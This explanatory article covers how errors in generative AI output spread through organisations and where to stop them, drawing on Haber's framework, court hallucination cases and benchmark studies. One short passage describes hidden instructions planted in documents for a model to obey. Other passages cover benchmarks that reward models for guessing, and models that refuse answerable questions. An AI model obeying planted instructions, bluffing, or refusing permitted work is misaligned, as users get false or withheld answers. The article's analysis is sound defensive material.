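# Limiting the spread of flawed AI output in organisations: prevention, interception, controlled adoption, correction and resilience

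## How a flawed AI output spreads and where it can be stopped

Limiting the spread of flawed AI output means keeping the errors of generative AI, software that writes text, figures or code on request, out of the documents and decisions that other people rely on, and repairing the damage when an error gets through. Output is flawed if it is wrong, fabricated, outdated or missing something that matters. Companies, courts, hospitals and ministries now draft reports, filings and code partly with these tools. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and a likely sentence can be false. An organisation that uses one should expect some errors in its drafts, and the harm they do depends largely on how far they spread.

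In *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (*Arizona State Law Journal*, 2026), Eldar Haber, who teaches law at the University of Haifa, offers a theory of how flawed AI output spreads and proposes five stages at which to interrupt it. He writes mainly for regulators and professional bodies, but most of his proposals also apply to a single organisation.

### Five kinds of error

Some errors take more work to find than others. A fabrication is something the model made up, such as a court case, a study, a quotation or a person. The best-known form is the fabricated citation, a reference to a source that does not exist, and a search in the right database usually exposes it. A misdescribed source is harder to detect because it exists but does not say what the draft claims, so someone has to read it.

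An omission leaves out something the reader needed. Haber gives the example of a legal research tool that misses a controlling precedent (an earlier ruling that binds the court) and returns an answer that looks complete. Every statement in the answer is true, so checking each one will not reveal the omission. An outdated fact was once true, such as a statement of a rule that has since been repealed.

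Faulty reasoning can produce a bad conclusion from sound material. In a 2024 Dutch tax dispute, a party asked ChatGPT for ten cars comparable to a Ferrari 812 Superfast and based a valuation on the list. The cars existed, but the court in The Hague rejected the comparison because nobody had shown that an ordinary buyer would see them as alternatives. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) similarly describes legal mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that hurt the client in ways that are easy to miss.

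One document often contains several kinds of flaw. In 2024, the federal appeals court for the western United States struck out a brief that cited two invented cases and misrepresented thirteen others, so deleting the invented cases would have left most of the errors in place. A claim can also be true while its citation is wrong. The same year, the United States Tax Court struck out a memorandum that stated the law correctly but had bad citations.

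Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarises a LawDistrict analysis of 3,609 errors in court documents, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. ("Hallucination" is the usual word for content a model has made up.) These figures cover only errors that courts notice and attribute to AI. If a brief overlooks a precedent, the judge will probably blame a weak lawyer, so omissions may be much more common than such a tally suggests.

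### One false statement, from draft to reuse

Suppose a health authority prepares a report on missed hospital appointments. The report contains 200 checkable claims, meaning single statements that someone can check against a source, and 10 of them are wrong. One of the 10 is that a 2023 trial found that text reminders cut missed appointments by 38%, but no such trial took place.

The sentence begins in an AI draft, when an analyst asks for evidence on reminders and the reply cites authors, a journal and a year. At this step, only its form makes it credible. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited 2.47 million biomedical papers for references that do not exist. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the fake references they found fitted the paper's topic, followed the correct format,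 credited real researchers and carried plausible years. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated, and all 18 suited its narrow surgical subject.

AI can add a fake citation even when the analyst hasn't asked for a source. Topaz began studying fabricated citations after an AI application he was using to polish his own paper added one. It passed several layers of peer review before an editor spotted it, he told CBS News in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

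Next the analyst pastes the paragraph into a colleague's document, where nothing shows that an AI wrote it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs, may have led the analyst to accept the flawed sentence. Now people may trust it because it comes from someone they know. The memorandum in the Tax Court case came from a paralegal, and the lawyer had not reviewed it. In an Australian case of the same year, a research module inside a firm's practice software generated a list of authorities, and neither the lawyer who submitted it nor anyone else at the firm checked that the authorities were valid.

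Then somebody approves the report, and from that point the health authority is vouching for the 38% figure. The approver may have checked very few facts. Suppose the director checks 20 of the 200 claims at random. There is about a one in three chance that her sample includes none of the ten errors, in which case she signs with more confidence than if she had checked nothing.

An official signature can give flawed AI output legal force as well as credibility. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert, recounts how a law clerk to a federal judge in Mississippi used a generative AI tool on a draft that was issued as a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order, against a state education law. The order cited an appellate decision that does not exist, misidentified the parties, invented excerpts of the legislation and attributed declarations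 to fictitious people. After the order had taken legal effect, the district court called the errors clerical and said that the draft should never have reached the docket. In October 2026 the appeals court vacated the preliminary injunction in the case and sent the case to a different judge.

Once the health authority publishes its report, people can cite the sentence by page number, and search engines and databases will index the report. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) traces one false case through this step. In June 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of rulings that ChatGPT had invented. He attached one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his own opinion, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, added the full text anyway and turned its citations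 into links, which led to other fake cases. Within days both had replaced the text with a disclaimer and a picture of the document. By June 2026 Lexis listed 289 later rulings that cited *Mata*. Only one other court had cited "Varghese", while disciplining a lawyer over invented cases.

Databases can therefore isolate a falsehood, but everyone involved knew from the first day that "Varghese" was fake, and nobody knows that about the 38%.

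The last step is reuse, which makes the error harder to detect. A second health authority writes that reminders cut missed appointments by 38% and cites the first authority's report. That report is real and does say this, so checking that the cited source exists no longer exposes the fabrication. A checker would also have to look for the trial that the first report cites, which is missing. Topaz and his colleagues worry about this route in medicine. Review articles in their audit had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers, and reviews often form the basis of clinical guidelines. At the time of the audit, publishers had not responded for 98.4% of the affected papers. These findings show that fabricated citations could reach clinical guidelines this way, but not that any patient's treatment changed as a result.

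The next user of a flawed output may also be an AI tool. Many such tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and then write from what they find. This reduces fabrication, but Haber points out that it relies on the collection being free of errors. A tool that retrieved the health authority's report would quote the 38% accurately and link to the page. Haber presents this as a future danger and does not trace an actual case.

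### Five places to stop it

Haber based his framework partly on how organisations handle computer break-ins, as described in the 2012 revision of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (SP 800-61). He summarises the guide's stages as preparation, detection, containment, mitigation and adaptation after the incident; a 2025 revision rearranges them. He borrows the premise that nobody can prevent every incident, so organisations need layers of defence, each built on the assumption that the previous one sometimes fails.

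His own terms are prevention, containment, control, mitigation and resilience. "Containment" and "control" are easy to mix up, and plainer names help.

| Plain name | Haber's name | When it acts | What it would do about the invented trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Prevention | Before a draft exists | The tool works from a vetted library, and the trial never appears |
| Interception | Containment | Before anyone relies on the draft | A checker searches for the trial and cannot find it |
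| Controlled adoption | Control | At approval | The director will not sign until a named person has confirmed the references |
| Correction | Mitigation | After publication | The authority withdraws the figure and tells those who copied it |
| Resilience | Resilience | Throughout | Records show how the sentence got in, and the checks change |

Some of the plain names also cover less than Haber's original stages. His control stage includes courts, regulators and peer reviewers as well as the organisation's own approval. Much of his resilience stage concerns whole professions: licensing boards that revise their guidance on AI every two years, and a national clearing house for reports of AI errors, modelled on aviation safety.

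The security model has a separate stage for detection. Haber folds detection into the other stages, mostly containment, although his theory is about errors that nobody detects. Security teams have some alarms to watch, but a false sentence in a report sets off none, so correction cannot begin until somebody happens to notice the error. An organisation that adopts the five stages should decide who will look for errors after publication.

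Haber describes his recommendations as a generalised, non-exhaustive starting point and says that the stages do not necessarily deserve equal resources. He has not run the recommendations as a programme anywhere or compared organisations with and without them, and he leaves it to later researchers to find ways of tracing a ripple. The framework is a good list of places to look, but evidence that any particular measure works has to come from elsewhere.

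### Do AI errors spread differently from human ones?

Haber argues that AI errors need special arrangements because the same error can reach many people, whereas human errors are scattered. One lawyer misquotes a case, another misreads a statute, and someone nearby usually catches each mistake. A model can give the same fabricated precedent to lawyers at many firms, and because they all come across it separately, it looks like common knowledge. If he is right, a second opinion is much less useful when the second person consulted the same tool.

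The best evidence for this comes from programming. Programmers install ready-made packages of code by name from public registries, and language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In a 2025 study, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models and found 205,474 distinct invented names in 576,000 code samples. Haber cites their finding that 43% of the invented names came up consistently when they repeated the query. An attacker can register one of these names and fill the package with malicious code, which programmers may then install on a model's recommendation.

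Those models date from mid-2023 to mid-2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 by four different companies. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the level of the better commercial models two years earlier. All five invented the same 104 names. A programmer who got one of those names from two rival assistants could reasonably, but wrongly, take the agreement as confirmation that the package exists. This is the false consensus that Haber describes. Churilov's measurement was fairly strict, since he fixed his definitions in advance and checked each candidate name against the live registries in two rounds.

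Other figures in the same work suggest a more limited risk. Churilov notes that 81% of the invented names in the Spracklen study were each produced by only one model, so most fabrications did not cross from one product to another. Attackers have not rushed to claim the names either, as only about 1% were registered within six months. However, at least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

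Evidence about package names also may not apply to reports. A package name is a short string of predictable parts, so two models can easily produce the same one, whereas a citation with authors, title, year and page can vary far more. Haber's example of lawyers at different firms receiving an identical fake precedent is hypothetical. He does give a real case of duplicated errors in prose, in which template errors from a supplier of automated sports stories appeared in fifteen Gannett newspapers. But those papers all took the same feed, so a human agency reporter's mistake would have reached all fifteen too.

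As a human baseline, Haber searched federal rulings from 1980 to 2022 and found no case in which a court had sanctioned a lawyer for citing nonexistent decisions under Rule 11, which makes lawyers answerable for what they file. The federal courts have had more than 75 such cases since 2023. The change is striking, but the search covered only one rule and one form of words, so it would miss any judge who wrote "fictitious" or ignored the bad citation.

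Topaz's audit gives a better baseline. Throughout 2023, the rate stayed at about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Papers take months to be published after submission, so the team would not expect much AI-written text in them until mid-2024. The 2023 figure is therefore close to a human rate, though it includes some references counted as fabricated because of gaps in the indexes. In the first seven weeks of 2026, the rate was 56.9 per 10,000. The team suspects language models but does not rule out other causes, such as more activity by paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. Fabricated references are still rare, at 4,046 of 97.1 million over the whole period, or one in 24,000.

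Both comparisons concern fabrication, and neither measures how often human authors misdescribe real sources, which Haber acknowledges they do. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether an AI-assisted report contains more wrong claims than the report it replaced. The health authority would learn more from the ten errors in its 200 claims if it checked 200 claims from a pre-2022 report in the same way.

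It can be hard to tell whether an error came from AI. In 2024, Spain's Constitutional Court reprimanded a lawyer for citing nineteen decisions that it had never made. He blamed a database, but the court held that the origin of the error did not matter because he had a duty to check. In the same year, an Israeli lawyer was caught using quotations that appeared in none of the judgments he cited, and he insisted that he had written them himself.

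An analysis of 20 AI models found that the newest almost never attribute information to nonexistent academic sources, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in *Nature*. This later evidence goes against Haber's claim, based on press reports from 2025, that hallucinations increase as models improve. However, the analysis is a blog post without peer review, and Topaz replied that fabricated references in published papers have still increased, probably because people use older models alongside new ones. Churilov's figures for fabricated packages have also barely changed, so fabrication seems to be declining in some uses and persisting in others.

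Haber's claim is therefore well supported for package names, and plausible but unmeasured for prose. He anticipates the objection that examples are lacking, and replies that this proves little because errors that have become accepted knowledge are by definition the ones nobody has found. That is true, but it also means that almost no evidence could count against him. An organisation can act on the more modest claim that agreement between AI tools is not verification.

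### What the court cases can and cannot measure

Most of the known individual cases come from courts, and most counts of them trace back to Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. In April 2025 he began listing rulings in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. His list had 979 cases on 1 March 2026 and 1,455 in May. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 from the database on 10 October. The latest figure is 2,334, from a profile of Charlotin in the *ABA Journal* of 23 November, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

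The quarterly numbers that Robert gives are more informative than a running total, which can only go up. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. The counts for recent quarters may still rise as more rulings come to light. His view of the whole collection is calmer than the headlines about it: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

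Nobody can turn these counts into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without error or contained errors that went unchallenged. "I can only cover cases where people got caught," Charlotin told Hiltzik (2025) in *AI 'hallucinations' are a growing problem for the legal profession*. Some entries record a fine, others only a warning, and a few concern AI use that a party alleged but no one confirmed. By Vaquill's count, people without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries. The list is also a poor guide to which products to avoid, because the tool is unidentified or only implied in 466 of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers.

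A smaller British collection has the same limits. Lee (2026) knew of two or three cases in February 2025, and his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* had 100 entries by October 2026, including suspected and disputed cases. He attributes 64% of them to people who represented themselves and 18% to lawyers, but warns that these percentages do not show which group errs more often.

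Courts are also unusually good at catching errors, because the other side has a reason to look up every citation and a judge may check them again. Haber observes that contracts, internal legal analysis and compliance filings have no such opponent. A report on missed appointments has none either, so its ten errors could stay there for years.

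## Preventing errors before a draft exists

The health authority's analyst asked an AI tool for evidence on text reminders, and it returned a trial that never took place. Earlier decisions had made this error likely: staff were allowed to use AI to look for evidence, this tool was chosen, it was given no library to search, and the request called for an answer whether or not one existed. Prevention means making those decisions differently, which Haber expects to reduce errors but not eliminate them.

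### Which tasks to keep from AI

A sensible division of tasks depends on why models make things up when they could decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns, so spelling errors disappear as models grow, but some facts are arbitrary and follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the same work, compares these facts to a pet's birthday, which no program could work out from a photograph of the pet.

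Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. They consider a set of statements, half true and half random falsehoods of the same type, and classify each as true or false by the probability the model gives it. The model's own rate of false statements will be at least about twice the error rate of this classification. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the bound is roughly the share that appear only once in the training text. If that share is 20%, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

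In the second stage, developers refine the model and judge it by standard tests. Most of these, including nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure would therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that never bluffs. This is an argument about incentives, but it has some experimental support. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training cut wrong answers without badly damaging performance, especially in larger models.

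The facts most at risk are therefore specific ones that few texts mention, such as the sample size of a small trial or the page number of a ruling. These are also the facts people want citations for. An organisation can bar requests that rely on the model's memory for such facts, like "find me evidence on reminders" with no documents attached, and still let staff use AI to shorten a paragraph or draft a letter from notes.

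Counting and arithmetic belong in a spreadsheet or calculation tool. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. A later DeepSeek model that spells out its reasoning gave the right answer, 1, so this weakness depends on the model.

Tasks that require completeness, such as finding every rule that applies to a contract, also need caution, because checking the answer does not reveal what it omits. Organisations shouldn't rely on AI alone for such a search unless somebody can do it independently.

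### Which tool to approve

Later results contradict Haber's claim that hallucinations increase as models improve, so the claim is not a good reason for an organisation to stay on an old version.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience test in November 2025. The test has 6,000 questions in six areas, including law, health and business. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. Scores range from −100 to 100. At launch only three models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. The best score rose to 33 in the company's April 2026 results and 44 in its September results. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, but the leader in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) still reached 54.

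Wrong answers have also become less common among the models that answer the most questions correctly. In April, GPT-5.5 had the most correct answers, 57%, and subtracting its net score of 20 from that implies that about 37% of its answers were wrong. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* noted at the time that the model had more knowledge than its rivals but less often responded that it didn't know. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers, 68%, and the same calculation implies that about 22% were wrong. These expert-level questions test recall, so the 22% doesn't predict the error rate in a report drafted from supplied documents.

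Buyers can misread the "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. Since its net score isn't among the top three, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It rarely gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, which is valuable, but users will often get no answer.

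Rates of fabricated citations have fallen less steadily. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive default models of free ChatGPT on the same 92 legal drafting requests and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The share that were fabricated or carried the wrong case name was about 25% with early models, 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The requests imitated filings that courts had already flagged, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary use, but they leave out real rulings that the model misdescribed. Newer models also put more citations in each document and choose less famous cases, which take longer to verify.

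Results for academic references are also uneven. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the fabrication rate fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between two versions of Anthropic's Haiku. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, giving more right and more wrong answers. So although the best models have improved a great deal, the next version of a given product may be worse at the task an organisation needs it for. Organisations should therefore approve one specific version and test again at each upgrade, which requires a log of tool versions.

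Specialist products need the same scrutiny. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 questions, fixed in advance, to a LexisNexis tool and two from Thomson Reuters, and checked the answers by hand. LexisNexis was then advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The tools made false statements, or cited sources that did not support their claims, between 17% and 33% of the time. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model.

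The 17–33% range describes products of spring 2024, though people still quote it in the present tense. A newer study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), examined eight systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four models, on 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The systems were research set-ups rather than commercial products, and their newest model, GPT-5, was already a year old.

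A hospital has even less evidence to rely on, because the health questions in AA-Omniscience test what a model can recall, while a clinical product adds its own library, instructions and filters to the model.

### Testing the tool on questions with known answers

To verify a tool before approving it, an organisation needs to test it on questions whose answers are already known. Many buyers skip this test. A 2026 survey cited in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found that 83% of in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their AI spending was working.

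The health authority could draw 100 questions from reports it has already verified and test the tool on them, using the same library and instructions that staff will use. Some questions should rest on a false premise, such as "What did the 2023 trial of text reminders find?", where the only correct reply is that there was no such trial. Das and colleagues found high error rates on questions of this kind. Magesh and colleagues report that Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's mistaken premise about how Justice Ginsburg had voted on same-sex marriage and added more false information.

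Someone then marks each answer as right, wrong or declined. If the tool cites a source, the marker should open it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a test should check whether the source supports the claim for the relevant jurisdiction and date, not only whether the source exists. The marker should also recheck answers that don't match the answer key, since the key may be incomplete. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that such answers can still be valid.

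Suppose the tool gets through all 100 questions without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^100. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

A tool that errs about 3% of the time would still answer 100 questions without error once in twenty attempts. A clean run of 100 therefore lets the authority rule out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives the approximate limit for a clean run, so a limit of 1% takes about 300 clean answers. With one error in 100 answers, the limit rises to 4.7%.

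At an error rate of three per cent, a report with 200 claims would contain six wrong ones. The rate also depends on whether it counts faulty claims or answers with at least one fault, and a supplier could honestly advertise either figure. In the Das study, 1.5% of the claims that GPT-5 with keyword search made about data protection law were faulty. Its average answer contained about 18 claims, and 20% of its answers had at least one fault.

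The calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of those staff will ask. A hundred easy questions are therefore weak evidence, and asking each one ten times is not equivalent to testing a thousand different questions. The authority should also decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to excuse the errors it finds.

A vendor's benchmark can't replace this test because it uses different questions and usually a different library. The GPT-5 system made errors in 20% of its answers on data protection law but 8% of those on the civil code. Questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally produced fewer errors than those written from the point of view of civil officers or ordinary citizens, so a vendor's test with lawyers may understate how often a tool would err on a public helpdesk. Vendors also choose what to count. For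 example, a promise about linked citations covers only whether the link leads to a real ruling, not whether the ruling supports the sentence that cites it.

Questions that may have leaked into models' training data seem to have little effect on AA-Omniscience scores. Artificial Analysis published a tenth of the original questions, and when it compared 86 models on public and private questions in October, the average difference was 0.2 points.

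### Which sources to supply

The analyst's tool wrote without consulting any documents. Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model documents to draw on, which Magesh and colleagues compare to sitting an open-book exam. The system searches a collection for documents that share words with the question or resemble it in meaning, then adds the best-matching passages to the request. The model writes its answer from the question and those passages.

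Search fails when the right document is missing, or when a similar one from the wrong place or year ranks above it. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law by applying a standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Any large law library still holds decades of text that states the old rule, and the wording of those passages does not show that they are obsolete.

Selection can crowd out the useful passage with others that only look relevant, and Magesh and colleagues cite evidence that such distractions make answers worse. To show how much these two steps matter, the table gives the share of answers with at least one faulty claim in the Das study, for the same two models with each search method.

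| Model | Search method | Data protection law (English) | Civil code (French) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Shared words | 30.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4 | Similar meaning | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | Shared words | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 | Similar meaning | 36.2% | 22.0% |

GPT-4 did better with one method and GPT-5 with the other, so nobody could have predicted the best combination by picking the best model and the best method separately. However, the percentages are rough. On the civil code, four of the eight systems have more answers with a contradicted claim than with any faulty claim, which is impossible if both counts use the same labels.

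Even when the search finds a good passage, the model may misread it or add to it when writing. Westlaw's tool, for example, made up a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. A model may also follow a general rule that appeared thousands of times in its training data when the retrieved passage states an exception. Kalai and colleagues note that the incentive to guess remains when the search finds nothing useful.

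All three steps can work properly and still produce a false statement if the source contains false material. Westlaw and Lexis both held the text of the invented "Varghese" ruling for a few days in 2023, and a tool that searched them then could have quoted it accurately. An organisation can reduce this risk by keeping its own AI-assisted drafts out of the collection until somebody has verified them, and by making one person responsible for removing repealed rules and withdrawn papers.

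Some contamination is deliberate. An outsider can hide instructions in a document, hoping the model will obey them when it reads the file. Haber lists defences such as removing hidden text and keeping the system's instructions in a separate channel from the documents, but attackers adapt to these, and he does not consider the problem solved.

### How to phrase the task

The question "Do the attached documents report any trial of text reminders?" allows the answer to be no, whereas "Find the 2023 trial showing that reminders work" assumes that the trial exists. The instruction could continue: "Give the document and page for each claim. If the documents do not answer the question, write 'not found'." The page numbers also save time for the person or automated reference checker reviewing the draft.

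Kalai and colleagues propose a more exact instruction for tests. Under it, the model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right one earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses nine points at a threshold of 90% and three at 75% (the paper misprints the three as two).

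Models don't always obey such an instruction. When Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports better results from a 50-question test. An instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from giving wrong answers where they should have declined, but it also made both models refuse 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test was small and the models are old, so it is better evidence that such instructions can cause unnecessary refusals than of how often they do.

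The choice of model and setting probably matters more than the prompt's wording. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measured how often models gave a wrong answer when they could have refused. The rate was 98–99% for GPT-4.1 and 3–4% for the small GPT-5 models. Anthropic's models averaged 11%, with some as low as 3% when they reasoned before answering and others as high as 28% when they did not. An organisation can run its known-answer test with reasoning on and off to see which setting works better for its own questions.

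Every such measure blocks some useful answers. Haber warns that a filter strict enough to block all unverifiable material could keep a lawyer from new scholarship on an emerging theory, or a doctor from preliminary research on a novel treatment, while a loose one lets fabricated studies through. In tests by Magesh and colleagues, Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of questions. Refusals can also make a tool look more reliable than it is. Of the five models that Churilov tested for invented software packages, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest error rate per response (2.15%) but the highest per package named (5.02%), largely because it refused 31.5% of the requests.

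The authority can use the threshold *t* to set the filter by asking how many useful answers one wrong answer would cancel out. For a list of ideas that an analyst will discard the same day, the number may be one, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. For figures in a published report, it could be nine or more, and the authority should then accept that the tool will often give no answer.

### Personal accounts and staff training

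Staff who find the approved tool too strict or too slow can open ChatGPT on their own phones. The vetted library and tested instructions no longer apply, and the organisation may not know which model produced the text. The citation rates that Liu and colleagues measured are relevant to this kind of use because their study tested the models then available without a paid account. Haber considers individual use the hardest part of the problem for regulators, since it happens largely outside any institution's oversight.

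A ban on unapproved AI tools is hard to enforce because the employer can't see employees' accounts. It may still be necessary for confidential material, which Haber says lawyers must not put into a tool that could expose it. Making the approved tool convenient and asking staff to say when a passage came from another tool, without punishing those who do, probably does more than a ban to limit errors. A manager can then have that passage checked as if nobody had verified any of it.

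Approving an AI tool does not ensure that people check its output. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. California now requires its courts to adopt generative AI policies that address hallucinated output. Such a policy gives staff a rule to follow, but its adoption does not show how many errors it prevents.

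The same goes for training. Haber cites a 2024 study by Kox and Beretta in which people evaluated descriptions of AI incidents. Those who knew more about AI differed from the others in how much they trusted and used it, but not significantly in how they judged the incidents. The study measured opinions, but employers need to know whether trained staff put fewer false claims into their drafts. According to Liu and colleagues, lawyers caught with unchecked citations often blame a lack of time, which training would not fix.

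An organisation can test whether training reduces errors by training half of its teams first and having checkers compare drafts from the two groups without knowing which group wrote each. If 5% of the claims in untrained staff's drafts are wrong, as at the health authority (ten in 200), and training halves that rate, the organisation needs to check about 900 claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only 200 from each, a difference of ten errors against five could easily be due to chance.

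## Checking a draft before anyone relies on it

Even a well-chosen tool leaves some errors in a draft. Suppose ten of the 200 claims in the health authority's report are still wrong, and three of those ten rest on fabricated citations. At the interception stage, Haber would match the amount of checking to the stakes, with a simple prompt to review minor material and compulsory verification for high-risk professional work. He says less about how to verify a document, but the easiest first step is to divide it into parts.

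### Splitting the draft into claims

Someone who reads a report from start to finish mostly judges whether it makes sense, and false sentences in AI drafts usually make sense. Errors are easier to find by checking each claim separately. For example, the sentence "A 2023 trial found that text reminders cut missed appointments by 38%, so we should send them to every patient" contains four claims that a checker can mark right or wrong: a trial took place in 2023, it tested text reminders, missed appointments fell by 38%, and the result would hold for every patient.

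In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems work through real hospital cases and broke each decision into parts, such as a diagnosis, a test or a factual claim. They rated each part on whether it was medically acceptable and how much harm it could do. An unnecessary test, for example, may be unacceptable but harmless, and an acceptable treatment may still carry some risk. The whole decision took the worst rating given to any part, so good recommendations could not offset a dangerous one.

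The claims in a report need a similar ranking because checkers run out of time. At six minutes a claim, 200 claims take twenty hours. The authority can rank claims by what would happen if they were wrong. The 38% figure goes at the top because the recommendation depends on it and other authorities will quote it. The year a clinic opened goes near the bottom. If 40 claims are in the top group, checking them in full takes four hours, and checkers can look at the rest more quickly. Ranking claims by how doubtful they look works poorly, because a fabricated claim can look as plausible as a true one.

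People also disagree about how serious an error's consequences could be. In a study by Chen and colleagues, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on which ones could cause moderate or severe harm was only slightly better than chance. Two people should therefore separately grade the claims in the most important sections, and each claim should keep the higher of its two grades.

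An AI tool can split a draft into claims if someone checks that it leaves nothing out. Chen and colleagues had a model split hospital notes into single events, required a word-for-word quotation for each event, and checked every quotation against the original text. If each claim in a draft also needed a quotation, a simple program could list the sentences that no claim covers.

### Three questions about each citation

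The checker should first establish whether the source exists by searching a database for its title and authors. Following the link in the draft is not enough, because a fabricated citation can include a working link to a different paper. The check on the 2023 trial ends here, because there is no source to find.

If a cited source exists, the checker still has to open it and find the relevant passage to see whether it says what the draft claims. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an AI assistant that answers questions about skin disease from a library of guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Its sources were real because they came from that library, but doctors judged that only 61% of them supported the answer that cited them.

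The final check is whether the source supports the conclusion. Suppose a cited trial is real and found that reminders reduced missed appointments from 8% to 5%. "Cut by 38%" is correct, but the reminders prevented three missed appointments in every hundred, which may not justify the cost. If the trial enrolled only students at one clinic, it is also weak evidence about elderly patients across a region. A source can also seem to support a wrong answer. When most of the doctors rating a question thought at least one source supported the assistant's answer, the answer was still wrong 7% of the time.

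### Looking for what is missing

Checking the statements in a draft will not reveal what it leaves out. In the hospital cases that Chen and colleagues examined, the most common failure was leaving out something urgent, which physicians said accounted for 42% of the faults. Settling on a diagnosis too early accounted for 15%.

The checker therefore needs a list of what the document should contain. Chen and colleagues had specialists write a reference for each disease, setting out its risks and the likely consequences of errors and omissions. A list for the report on missed appointments might include the cost of the scheme, studies that found no effect, patients without mobile phones, and the date of the attendance figures. Somebody should write the list before reading the draft, because once they have seen its headings, they may find it hard to think of others.

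Some items require a fresh search. To find out whether the draft leaves out unfavourable trials, the checker has to look for them herself. A list also covers only the omissions its author foresaw, so when a reader points out a missing topic, the authority should add it to the list for the next report.

### Why people accept wrong answers

A careful procedure can still fail because of automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides its effects into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. An influential review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, attributes over-reliance on machines to how people divide their attention. Someone with 200 claims to check looks hardest at the ones that seem odd, and few claims in AI drafts do.

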